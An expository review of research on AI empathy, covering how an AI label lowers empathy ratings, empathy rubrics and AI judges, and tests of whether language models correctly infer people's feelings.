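Changing the label from chatbot to physician raised the empathy rating by 0.25 to 0.35 points. Changing the text from the physician's to ChatGPT's raised it by about 1 point. The text therefore mattered roughly three times as much, and ChatGPT's replies stayed ahead even when every label was true (3.30 against 2.58). (The 3.25 reported earlier for ChatGPT is lower than both of its empathy averages here, so the researchers must have calculated it differently.)

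The label also changed ratings of information quality, although the information was identical. This is better evidence of a halo effect than the five ratings moving together, because a real difference between the replies can't explain it.

The results call for some caution because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't correctly say who had supposedly written the reply. The groups with the chatbot label ended up about half the size of the others (476 people against 978). If many people were excluded because they forgot or disbelieved that label, those who remained may have been unusually attentive or held unusual views about AI.

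### Choosing people but preferring AI's replies

In most of these experiments, researchers decided whose reply each participant would get. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose the source and always labeled it truthfully. In the first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Each time, they picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply from that source, and rated it. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o wrote the AI replies.

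People chose the human deck more often but rated the AI's replies higher. The researchers call this the "AI empathy choice paradox" and found it in all four of their studies.

| Study | Human replies came from | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 152 adults | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2: 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3: 195 students | Crisis responders and selected members of the public | 62.1% | 0.18 |
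| 4: 148 adults | Other participants recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The lead is in ratings of empathy, except in the first study, which combined several questions. AI also led by similar amounts when participants rated how comforted, cared for and validated they felt. In the fourth study, the most realistic, participants described six situations from their own lives and later read replies that GPT-4o or another person had written for them. AI's lead was much smaller in that study and in the third, which used better human replies, than in the first two. AI replies also did not reliably feel more authentic than high-quality human replies or make people feel more connected to the writer.

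Participants had a modest preference for humans, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of them chose AI most of the time. The ratings aren't a fully fair comparison, because participants chose their source and may have picked AI for situations where they expected it to do well. The researchers also note that the preference for humans may have little to do with empathy, since people often avoid algorithms' advice on other subjects.

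In every study, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Replies that seemed to take more effort also got higher empathy ratings, and in the second study perceived effort accounted for about half of the variation within each person's empathy ratings. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether people really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were human. Either way, they knew they were reading a machine's output and still judged its effort from the text. The students who coded Ruben's replies likewise found ChatGPT's much less rushed, although ChatGPT would have written them in far less time than the physicians. Readers who misjudge effort because a reply is long and careful can misjudge understanding for the same reason.

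### What the label effect means for measurement

Empathy ratings must depend at least partly on something other than how well the writer understood the recipient. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, the model had the same information about everyone and wrote all the replies in the same way. Two groups who saw different labels on the replies still gave different ratings on average, and the labels couldn't have changed what the model had understood.

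Readers who aren't sure how much understanding lies behind a sentence may sensibly take into account who the label says wrote it. "I know how hard the first Christmas is" means more from a widow than from a chatbot, because the widow has lived through it. But the rating then measures what readers believe about the writer's understanding rather than the understanding itself, and in these experiments half of the readers had been misled about who the writer was.

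Empathy ratings could still contain some information about comprehension even if they are biased, just as a bathroom scale that adds two pounds still distinguishes heavy people from light ones. In Ruben's study, most of the difference in ratings came from the text. The label effect may also come mainly from the caring part of empathy, since it nearly disappeared for replies that emphasized understanding. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking how well a reply shows understanding instead of how empathetic it is. But a reply can sound understanding under either label and still be wrong about the person.

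For a company that wants to know how users will react to its chatbot, ratings with a true label are more realistic than blind ones, because users normally know they are talking to an AI. The label effect is then part of the reaction the company wants to measure, not a flaw in the ratings.

### The dispute over whether AI can empathize

Some scholars think these experiments miss the point because a machine can't empathize. According to The Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather consider simulating empathy with AI in health care impossible because AI can't experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve empathy from a human. Schaich Borg and Read connect this view with therapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where patients may need to feel that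 a caregiver wants to help because their well-being matters in itself.

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) gives two reasons why people value empathy less once they learn that it came from AI. First, they no longer feel that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. Second, human empathy takes time and emotional energy, which are limited, so someone who spends them on you shows that you matter. AI's empathy takes neither from the AI and is available to everyone, so it can't show that. Perry later helped run the nine label studies.

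The label studies support Perry's prediction that knowing a reply came from AI lowers its value. But she had written that this knowledge "demolishes any potential" for feeling that someone shares your emotions, and the overall drop in ratings was much milder. People's choices are stronger evidence for her view. According to the science magazine Nautilus, 40% of participants in one experiment were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply instead of getting a chatbot's immediately. The Harvard article adds that some people chose to wait just so that a human would read their story, even if nobody replied, so better wording can't explain their choice. The evidence on effort is more mixed. Wenger and colleagues' participants valued effort, especially from humans, but they thought the AI had made more of it.

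Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object to basing the case against AI empathy on how recipients see AI. They argue that a parent's empathy doesn't lose its value because the child doubts it, and that therapy can help people who are prejudiced against therapists. Attitudes can also change, as in an experiment they cite where people found an AI more empathetic after being told that it had caring motives. On whether empathy must be scarce to be valued, they point to research in which people became more empathic after learning that empathy is unlimited. The people they helped would hardly have valued that empathy less for being plentiful. Tagesson and Stenseke accept that AI may be unable to share feelings, but think that showing this would require studying AI rather than its recipients.

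Their argument also undermines using high ratings to show that AI does empathize. If raters' beliefs about an AI's motives can raise its empathy score, the score can't show what those motives are, or whether the AI has any.

Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, and deliberately leave aside whether AI can empathize. They argue that people can benefit from these expressions even when they know the empathy is simulated, much as a reader can care about a fictional character. AI also doesn't get tired, and in their informal tests ChatGPT didn't favor people from particular groups. They take Perry's point about effort seriously, and leave open whether people feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort. The dangers they list include chatbots validating selfish or harmful behavior and people losing patience with ordinary human empathy.

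This approach works well for judging whether a service comforts people, as long as the service is honest. Rubin's participants felt better when they wrongly believed that a human had replied, so a company that cared only about how recipients felt would have a reason to lie. Inzlicht and colleagues reject using empathic AI without telling people as dishonest and manipulative. An honest service therefore has to accept the lower ratings that come with an AI label.

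The two sides disagree much less about understanding. Perry told Nautilus that chatbots can express empathy that involves taking another person's perspective, but that they fake sharing the feeling. Inzlicht and colleagues warn that "empathic inaccuracy" is always a risk, even when the expressions are highly skilled. A model with no feelings might correctly infer that the promoted user is sad to leave her work, while a friend might mistake her sadness for fear of failing and sincerely share that fear. Asking her would show which of them had understood her, whether or not a machine can empathize.

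## Scoring rubrics and AI judges

When raters give a reply a single score for empathy, each rater decides what empathy means. A rubric leaves them less to decide because it splits empathy into several questions, with rules for scoring each one. Researchers can also put the rubric into a prompt and have an AI judge score thousands of replies.

### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, a widely used rubric designed for online forums where people with mental health problems help each other. Annotators score three parts of a reply as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

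| Part | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: the writer's warmth, compassion or concern | Everything will be fine | I feel really sad for you |
| Interpretations: an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | I understand how you feel | This must be terrifying |
| Explorations: questions about what the person hasn't said | What happened? | Are you feeling alone right now? |

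A reply that contains only advice or facts scores 0 on all three.

One reply to the promoted user from the first section reads, "Congratulations, and I'm glad you told me. It can be scary to take a step up, even when everyone is cheering. That self-doubt makes sense." The writer names their own feeling ("I'm glad"), which earns 2 for emotional reactions. They also name a specific feeling the user has ("That self-doubt makes sense"), which earns 2 for interpretations. The reply contains no questions, so it gets 0 for explorations. The total of 4 out of 6 is far above the average of 1.09 that Sharma and colleagues found on the support network TalkLife.

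But the reply is wrong about her, because she is sad to leave work she loves. The version that correctly names her sadness also scores 2, 2 and 0. A reply that only asked, "Are you unhappy about leaving your old job?" would total 2, although it is the only one of the three that invites her to say what she feels.

Annotators saw only the post and the reply, so "Interpretations" rewards a plausible reading, whether or not it is correct. Sharma and colleagues also trained a program to predict the annotators' scores. When they trained a version that saw only the replies, its accuracy on interpretations fell from 87.5% to 86.0% for TalkLife and from 84.0% to 83.6% for Reddit, which suggests that the post mattered little. Perhaps people on these forums rarely misread a post badly, so the program had little to learn from it. Even so, a score that a program can predict almost as well without the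 post is a weak measure of how well a reply fits the person who wrote the post.

Sharma and colleagues say they measured *expressed* empathy, which may differ from what the person seeking help perceives. They considered it ethically risky to ask vulnerable people for ratings, so they looked at their behavior instead. Across 235,000 TalkLife exchanges, people gave 45% more likes to strongly empathic replies than to replies without empathy. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes than replies without any, but 47% more answers. Training a chatbot to earn likes might therefore teach it to stop asking questions.

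Newer rubrics can have the same gap. Lv and colleagues had an AI judge choose the reply that better makes the user feel "understood", and told it not to reward template responses. That instruction may help the judge reject lazy replies, but not an original, detailed reply about a feeling the user doesn't have.

### How closely AI judges match experts

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI judges. It used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one side shared a problem and a person offered support. Each collection had its own rubric, one of which was EPITOME, and the four rubrics had 21 questions in total. Three communication experts, all coauthors of the paper, answered every question in the matching rubric for each conversation, producing 3,150 annotations.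 Three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) produced another 3,150, and crowdworkers contributed 2,844.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement is the average squared difference between two judges' scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Judges who always agree get a kappa of 1, and judges who agree no more than chance would predict get 0. The table shows some of the results. The first column of numbers gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts, and the other two give the kappas for Gemini and the crowd, each compared with the experts' median score.

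| What the judges scored | Expert with expert | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Whether the person would feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
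| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Experts agreed well about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed least about fluency and interpretations. Crowdworkers were more generous than experts on most questions. They found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME conversations, while experts found them in 20%. One crowdworker cited "I reconnected with an old friend" as evidence of understanding, though the writer was talking about their own life.

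Gemini's median of 0.60 is slightly higher than the experts' 0.58, but the comparison favors Gemini. The median of three experts' scores is a steadier target than any one expert's scores, and Gemini's prompt included pages of guidance on empathic replies and three examples that experts had scored. The result is still useful for anyone who wants to apply those standards cheaply, except when judging whether a reply dismisses emotions, which all three models did poorly. A company that relied on such a judge to catch dismissive replies would probably miss many of them.

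AI judges can also be too lenient. *EmplifAI*, a 2026 study of Japanese medical conversations, examined the cases where Gemini 2.5 Flash and human raters disagreed most. Gemini had given perfect scores to replies that the human raters scored much lower. When asked to explain its scores, it emphasized formality, accurate information and suitable advice.

### Why agreement doesn't establish accuracy

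Reliability is how consistently judges give the same reply the same score. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to, which here is how well a reply matches what the person felt. A valid score needs some reliability, because judges who disagree can't all be right. But even perfect agreement doesn't make a score valid, since the judges could all be wrong.

Of the 100 people who send the promotion message, 60 doubt themselves and 40 are sad about leaving their work. A model sends half of each group the reply about self-doubt and the other half the reply about sadness. Every judge gives the self-doubt reply a 2 and the sadness reply a 1, because the sadness reply seems to read too much into the message.

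| Reply | Score from every judge | Right about the person | Wrong about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Sadness | 1 | 20 | 30 |

The judges agree perfectly with each other (kappa = 1), but their scores correlate only 0.2 with whether the reply was right about the person's feeling. That correlation comes entirely from stereotype accuracy, because the scores reflect which feeling is more common but not which people have it.

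The same problem could be worse when an AI judge scores another model's replies. If both models were trained on similar text, they may fill the gaps in a message with the same assumptions, so the judge would approve a guess it would have made itself.

Kumar and colleagues had some evidence on validity, because in one of their collections the people who had shared their problems also rated how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen the replies made them feel. Experts agreed with each other fairly well on these six questions, with median kappas of 0.55 to 0.65, but their median kappa with the people's own ratings was only 0.11. The crowd's scores hardly matched the experts' but agreed better with the people's own ratings, with a median kappa of 0.33.

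Experts may have agreed with the people who had shared a problem more than kappa suggests. Those people mostly gave scores of 5 to 7 out of 7, and kappa falls when experts are stricter, even if they rank the replies in the same order. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that both the crowd and the people who had shared a problem inflated their scores to be polite, which would make the two groups agree for the wrong reason. Still, there is little reason to assume that agreement among experts shows whether people feel understood. Nobody in this comparison checked whether the replies were right about what the people felt.

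### Judging longer conversations

*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark that applies a rubric to conversations in which the person has already said a good deal, so a supporter has more information than a single post would give. It uses 300 unfinished dialogues, mostly taken from an earlier collection in which crowdworkers described real or plausible problems to a supporter. People and more than a dozen models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each wrote the supporter's next message. Every message had to be one to three sentences long, which largely removes the difference in length that complicated the Reddit study.

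AI judges compared pairs of messages on five dimensions:

- human alignment: whether the message sounds like a thoughtful person
- empathic responsiveness: whether it acknowledges and validates feelings
- attunement: whether it picks up the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation
- resonance: whether it moves the conversation forward in a way that suits the person
- task-following: whether it stays within the supporter's role and addresses the person's goals

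Five human judges compared each pair of messages without seeing the rubric and chose the one that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. They preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. GPT-5 ranked first overall and Polaris 4.0 ranked second. Some of the researchers work at Hippocratic AI, which makes Polaris. The models' prompt included an instruction to acknowledge feelings, which may have helped them.

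AI judges agreed with the human majority 78.7% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). Agreement fell to 61.3% on pairs where people were split. When AI judges disagreed with people, they tended to favor warm messages that could have gone to anyone, such as "That sounds really tough." They also agreed with each other more (85.9%) than with people, so they seem to share some preferences that people don't have. Several AI judges from different companies may therefore provide less independent confirmation than they appear to.

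In 20 of the dialogues, an AI had rewritten the messages of the person seeking support to make that person angry or resistant to help. Models that outperformed the average human supporter in the other dialogues only matched the average in these 20. Human supporters more often pointed out the tension or set limits, while the models kept offering reassurance.

Attunement comes closest to measuring understanding, but like EPITOME's interpretations, it is scored without checking whether the message is accurate. One of the rubric's examples of a high-scoring message tells someone stuck at home, "You're not lazy; you're exhausted and discouraged." That may be right, but he may instead be bored or afraid of what comes next. The judges had only the dialogue, and nobody asked the people whose problems it described. *HEART* acknowledges that it measures how empathic messages sound to evaluators, not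 how supported someone feels afterward.

### Ratings from the users themselves

In *SENSE-7* (2025), Suh, Le and colleagues collected ratings from the people who had the conversations. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company talked to a chatbot about their own work, writing or personal problems. Each was assigned to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 or one of two versions of GPT-4, all since replaced. After each of 695 conversations, participants rated every reply on overall empathy and seven dimensions, including whether the chatbot understood their emotions, point of view and circumstances.

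These users could notice misreadings that an outside judge would miss. One user opened with "simple steps to adopt", meaning a kind but firm leadership style, and the chatbot took this to mean adopting a child. A stranger reading the transcript might have found a gentle answer about adoption very understanding. The same user also marked replies down for not including videos, though they had never asked for any.

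Users who rated any of the chatbot's replies as poor gave the whole conversation an empathy rating 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after accounting for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. The poor reply may not have caused the whole difference, since some conversations probably went badly throughout. Reply length had no significant effect on ratings. People with a real task may be less impressed by a long answer than raters who only have to read it, and many users complained about generic lists of advice.

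Suh and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict the users' ratings from the full conversations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the actual ratings, so they distinguished better conversations from worse ones to some extent. But its accuracy looks high mostly because users seldom gave low ratings. GPT-4o picked the right one of five levels 48.7% of the time, while always answering "very good" would have been right about 47% of the time. It came within one level 96% of the time, and always answering "good" would have achieved 97%.

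Users know what they meant, so their ratings are better evidence of understanding than a stranger's, but those ratings are still perceptions. Users' answers on the seven dimensions were so closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is the maximum) that they behaved like a single scale, which is what a halo effect would produce. One user took a disclaimer that the chatbot's examples were "simplified" as a sign that the chatbot was considering their request from several perspectives, though it may have been a stock phrase. Users reported their mood before each conversation, so the researchers could also have tested accuracy simply by asking the model to guess those answers.

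*PAIR* (2026) compares users' ratings of how well a conversational agent understood them with the accuracy of its numerical estimates of their emotions. Users rated its understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, and the ratings had little to do with how far off the estimates were. But users never saw the estimates and judged the agent on what it said. The ratings may still have had some basis, since an agent could misjudge how bad someone feels and still understand what the problem is.

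### What users count as understanding

Users may judge empathy by different standards from the researchers who write rubrics. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 American chatbot users in mid-2025, all of whom had found a chatbot empathic at some point. The interviewees described five components of empathy: understanding, sharing a feeling, caring, expressing support and helping. Almost all saw a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most thought that it could understand them but couldn't share feelings or care.

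Users judged whether the chatbot understood them from what it wrote. It seemed to understand when it went beyond repeating their words, worked through their situation in depth, remembered details, asked insightful questions or recognized a feeling they hadn't mentioned. This is a stricter standard than the ten-tactic coding scheme, which counts both repeating someone's words and inferring a feeling as paraphrasing. However, a chatbot can show most of these signs without understanding the user accurately. For example, it can remember every detail of a breakup and still be wrong about why it hurts. Recognizing an unstated feeling is the best evidence on the list, because the user knows whether the chatbot is right.

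People may also be less strict in practice than in an interview. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a chatbot interviewed participants in 15 sessions. Participants found its constant acknowledgments, such as "wow, that's interesting", hollow. But some took simple paraphrasing as a sign that it was listening, and one liked how "you just repeat it in different ways".

One of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed doubted that a chatbot could be "uniquely empathetic", because it blends many people's experiences into what it thinks is the best answer. In the terms used earlier, he was describing stereotype accuracy and doubting that a chatbot could have distinctive accuracy. Others said that a chatbot's apparent understanding led them to share more sensitive information with it. That puts their privacy at risk, but it also gives the chatbot information about how they differ from other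 people, so seeming to understand someone could help it understand them later.

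## Tests of whether models infer feelings correctly

Some researchers have asked models what someone felt and compared the answers with that person's own report. Models usually do at least as well as people on these tests, but both are often wrong.

### Stories people told about themselves

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) uses the test most like the ones psychologists give to people. The team includes Perry, who had argued that AI can't convey the essence of human empathy. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives, and asked what the storytellers had felt. For comparison, 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, where they could also use faces, gestures and tone of voice.

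The models matched or outperformed the students, both overall and on positive and negative emotions separately, although the students saw the videos and the models did not. This fits the finding by Hodges and colleagues that people guessing someone's thoughts and feelings rely mainly on what that person says. Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone can be enough for an accurate judgment, and that people may not make full use of them.

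This is better evidence of understanding than any of the empathy ratings, because the storytellers supplied the correct answers. But the students were judging strangers, and a friend who knew the storyteller's history might have done better. A story told to explain an emotional event also contains much more information than the promoted user's short message. And some of the models' success may be stereotype accuracy, since anyone reading about a parent's death can infer a lot about how most people would feel.

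### Posts labeled by their authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, used shorter and messier texts. 123 American social media users uploaded 729 posts they had written in the past year, more than half of which included images. The users marked every emotion that each of their posts expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral".

Six other people then labeled the emotions in each post, using the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these traits. Five models also labeled every post: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each group, the researchers kept the emotions that a majority marked.

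They scored the labels in several ways. Precision is the share of the marked emotions that the author had also marked. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that the group found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the promoted user posts her news and marks sadness and pride. A model marks sadness, joy, nervousness and optimism. One of its four labels is right, so its precision is 0.25, and it marked one of her two emotions, so its recall is 0.5. Its F1 is about 0.33. A model that marked all 28 labels would include both of her emotions, but its low precision would reduce its F1 to about 0.13.

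The table shows the averages across the 28 labels. Because the researchers averaged each column separately, the formula doesn't give exactly the F1 shown.

| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, a simpler version of the weighted kappa that Kumar and colleagues used for AI judges. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters because most emotions are absent from most posts. If authors mark grief on 10% of their posts, someone who never marks grief will agree with them 90% of the time but get a kappa of 0. For individual emotions, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45. The median was 0.32 for the models, 0.28 for similar people and 0.23 for different people.

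The models did better than people, but most of the emotions they marked were ones the author hadn't marked, and they missed half of those the author had. People are bad at this task. On at least half of the posts, the majority labels from people unlike the author included none of the emotions the author had marked. A model can therefore outperform people and still often be wrong, so someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's reading of their feelings needs to know how often it is right.

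The models' lead in F1 came almost entirely from recall, and the majority vote may explain part of it. If three people each notice a different emotion that the author had marked, none of those emotions gets a majority, so all three correct answers are lost. The models generally agreed with each other more than people did, so they would have lost fewer correct answers this way. When Li and colleagues scored people individually, those similar to the author had an average recall of 0.39, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.29 in the table.

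People did slightly better when they belonged to the same group as the author, but telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. Millions of people share these traits, so knowing them does little to show how one author differs from others in the same situation.

Readers did best on posts containing words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labeled with love, excitement and optimism. Other difficult posts came from Reddit discussions that the readers couldn't see, or contained emotional language although the author had marked them "neutral". Some of these labels couldn't be inferred from the text. The researchers also suspected that some authors had labeled their posts carelessly, which would lower everyone's scores.

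Writers marked the emotions they believed their posts *expressed*, which may differ from what they felt. A user who had been promoted might post "So excited about my new role!" and mark excitement, although she was sad when she wrote it. The test would still score a model's answer of "excitement" as correct. The scores therefore measure how well readers recover what a writer meant to convey, which is only part of understanding the writer.

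### Filling in the missing word

*Fluent but Unfeeling*, by Shu, Joshi and colleagues, introduces a benchmark called EXPRESS, in which models read Reddit posts with the emotion words hidden and fill in the blanks. It contains about 33,700 posts from 2009 to 2024 whose writers named their own feelings, as in "I feel panicked". The posts average 259 words and cover 251 different emotion words.

The table shows results for some of the 14 models. In the last column, a word is correct if a standard word list links it to exactly the same basic emotions as the writer's word, so "angry" would be correct for "furious".

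| Model | Exact word | Same basic emotions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after seeing four similar posts with answers | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 31.8% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.7% | 28.5% |
| Flan-T5-large | 5.1% | 9.7% |

These scores understate how well the models infer feelings. The first measure counts "grateful" as a mistake when the person wrote "thankful", though that person would hardly feel misunderstood. The second requires a match on eight basic emotions and on whether the word is positive or negative, so many of the answers it counts as wrong are nearly right. GPT-4o's average F1 across these ten features was 0.71, compared with 0.32 for random guesses.

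When the models were wrong, they often used "anxious" or "frustrated" for feelings that writers had described more precisely, such as being disheartened, restless or panicked. They also weakened strong feelings, for example by guessing "afraid" when the writer was terrified. These mistakes make people sound more alike than they are, and a chatbot that made them could underestimate how badly someone needed help.

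EXPRESS partly measures how well a model predicts words. RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, did about as well as GPT-4o because its developers had trained it to fill in blanks. The posts were also public, so the models' training data may have included some of them with the emotion words in place. On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o did no better with the full text than with an excerpt about a quarter as long. Telling models to reason step by step made most of them worse.

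The researchers then tested whether experts could tell which word was the writer's. Three emotion experts read 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the writer had chosen words linked to different basic emotions. They picked the word that fitted better, without knowing who had chosen each. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's own word for 89. For the other 27, they thought both words fitted or couldn't agree.

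If these experts had written the answer key, GPT-4o would have received credit for nearly half of the answers that EXPRESS counted as wrong. Some of that credit might have been fair, because a person who writes that she is tired may also be overwhelmed, and only she could say whether she is. The experts all agreed on just 36% of the posts, so the text often didn't make the writer's feelings clear.

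### Guessing what someone wants

A helper often needs to know what someone wants as well as how they feel. *Reading Users' Minds from What They Say* (Zhu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) used comments from 24 people about products they had bought or planned to buy, such as luggage or headphones. Each person also described their goals, from practical steps to the kind of life they wanted, and then rated how strongly these goals reflected 13 psychological needs, including autonomy, security and recognition.

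The researchers asked 20 designers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer the same goals and needs from the comments. GPT-4 did about as well as the designers and better on some of the goals. GPT-3.5 also inferred goals well but had trouble with needs.

One person liked a portable charger because it was small and its battery lasted a long time. Their deeper goals were to stay connected and to feel safe knowing they could contact someone. GPT-4 suggested that they wanted to be "always connected and reachable" and to be organized. With another prompt, it said they wanted to be self-reliant and prepared. One designer's list included security, connection, competence, stimulation and autonomy.

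To score the goals, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. They calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. GPT-4's two answers scored 0.59 and 0.36, and the designer's scored 0.57. The scores are useful for comparing answers, but they don't show whether the person would have felt that GPT-4 or the designer had understood the point about safety.

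Cosine similarity especially inflates scores for the needs, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a user rates four needs 1, four 0.5 and the other five 0. A perceiver who knows nothing about the user and rates every need 0.5 would still score 0.74. Matching the designers on this measure may therefore require little insight into the individual.

Neither the designers nor GPT-4 made more accurate inferences when the comments were longer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that much of the necessary information may come from what the perceiver already knows, which would make the perceiver's accuracy closer to stereotype accuracy. They also point out that a perceiver may get no credit for noticing a need that the user isn't aware of. They recommend letting users judge the inferences, which would help in such cases, although users may also accept a flattering inference that is wrong.

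### The view of an average observer

A writer and outside readers may disagree about what the writer felt, so a model's answer can match one judgment and not the other. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) tested GPT-4 on texts that both the writers and other people had labeled. GPT-4's interpretations were closer to the readers' judgments than to the writers' own.

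GPT-4 also read 200 short stories that earlier researchers had each written to suggest one of 20 emotions. In one, a student does badly on a quiz because her instructor forgot to assign the reading, and the instructor refuses to raise her grade. GPT-4 and human readers rated how strongly the characters would feel each emotion. The correlations between their average ratings ranged from 0.67 for surprise to 0.97 for happiness. But the characters were invented, so the ratings show only that GPT-4 agrees with people about what someone in each situation would feel.

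This is consistent with the finding by Oded and colleagues that models can match a storyteller's own report of their feelings more accurately than individual students do. The average of many observers' judgments can be more accurate than most of the individual judgments and still be wrong about anyone the whole group would misread.

Tak and Gratch argue that many applications may need an average observer's view of what someone feels, at least when there is no information about the individual. For example, a program that writes stories should probably give its characters feelings that readers will recognize. But they say a system for personal therapy has to infer what the individual actually feels.

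Training models on outside observers' emotion labels may make it harder for them to infer what people feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested models trained this way on several datasets and found that they were worse at predicting people's own reports of their emotions than at predicting other observers' labels. Most large datasets contain only observers' labels, so a developer could improve a model's scores on them without making it better at understanding the people themselves.

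### Tests with an answer key

Psychologists also measure emotional intelligence with multiple-choice tests about imaginary people, which are much easier to run because every question has a fixed answer. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports results from five such tests, each given ten times to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores for comparison come from the tests' original validation studies.

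| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Basis for the answer key | People | Models (lowest–highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action in an upsetting situation | Experts' judgments | 52% | 78% (75–83%) |
| STEU | The emotion someone most likely feels, or its cause | A theory of what triggers each emotion | 60% | 78% (72–85%) |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions that best fit a longer story | Theory and research on signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% (80–90%) |
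| GECo Regulation | Two thoughts in response to one's own feelings at work | Research on healthy and unhealthy coping | 56% | 86% (78–92%) |
| GECo Management | How to respond to someone else's feelings at work | A theory of managing conflict | 45% | 75% (67–85%) |

On average, the models scored 81% and people scored 56%. Every model scored above the human average on every test. The models tended to do better on the questions that people found easier, with a correlation of 0.46, so models and people may use some of the same clues.

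The comparison between people and models on GECo Management isn't entirely fair. Test-takers are asked what they would most likely do, so a person who honestly reports that they would avoid an awkward conversation loses points if another answer is correct under the theory used for scoring. A model has no workplace habits to report and can choose the answer that looks best.

The human benchmark also depends on who takes the test. *Heartificial Intelligence* tested models on the STEU too, between June and November 2024, but compared them with psychology students in Sydney, who averaged 71% instead of 60%. GPT-4o still scored higher, at 80%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (71%) did about as well as the students. Most smaller models did much worse, and Falcon-7B scored 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

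The same three large models got perfect scores on another test, which asks why characters in short stories say things that aren't literally true. The human comparison groups were children aged 5 to 12, so the scores show that the models can follow a white lie or a double bluff, but not that they can do it better than an adult.

### What an answer key rewards

*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a summary of the research by Schlegel's team, gives an example of a question about emotions. Alex suddenly feels afraid while walking home from work, and the test-taker has to choose the most likely cause:

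- forgetting the office keys
- hearing laughter
- seeing a barking dog behind a fence
- hearing footsteps in a dark alley

The correct answer is the footsteps, but a real person in Alex's place might fear the dog if one had once mauled him, or the laughter if classmates had bullied him. Alex is fictional, so nobody can ask him. With no information about him, the only sensible answer is the most common reaction, and the test gives credit for knowing it.

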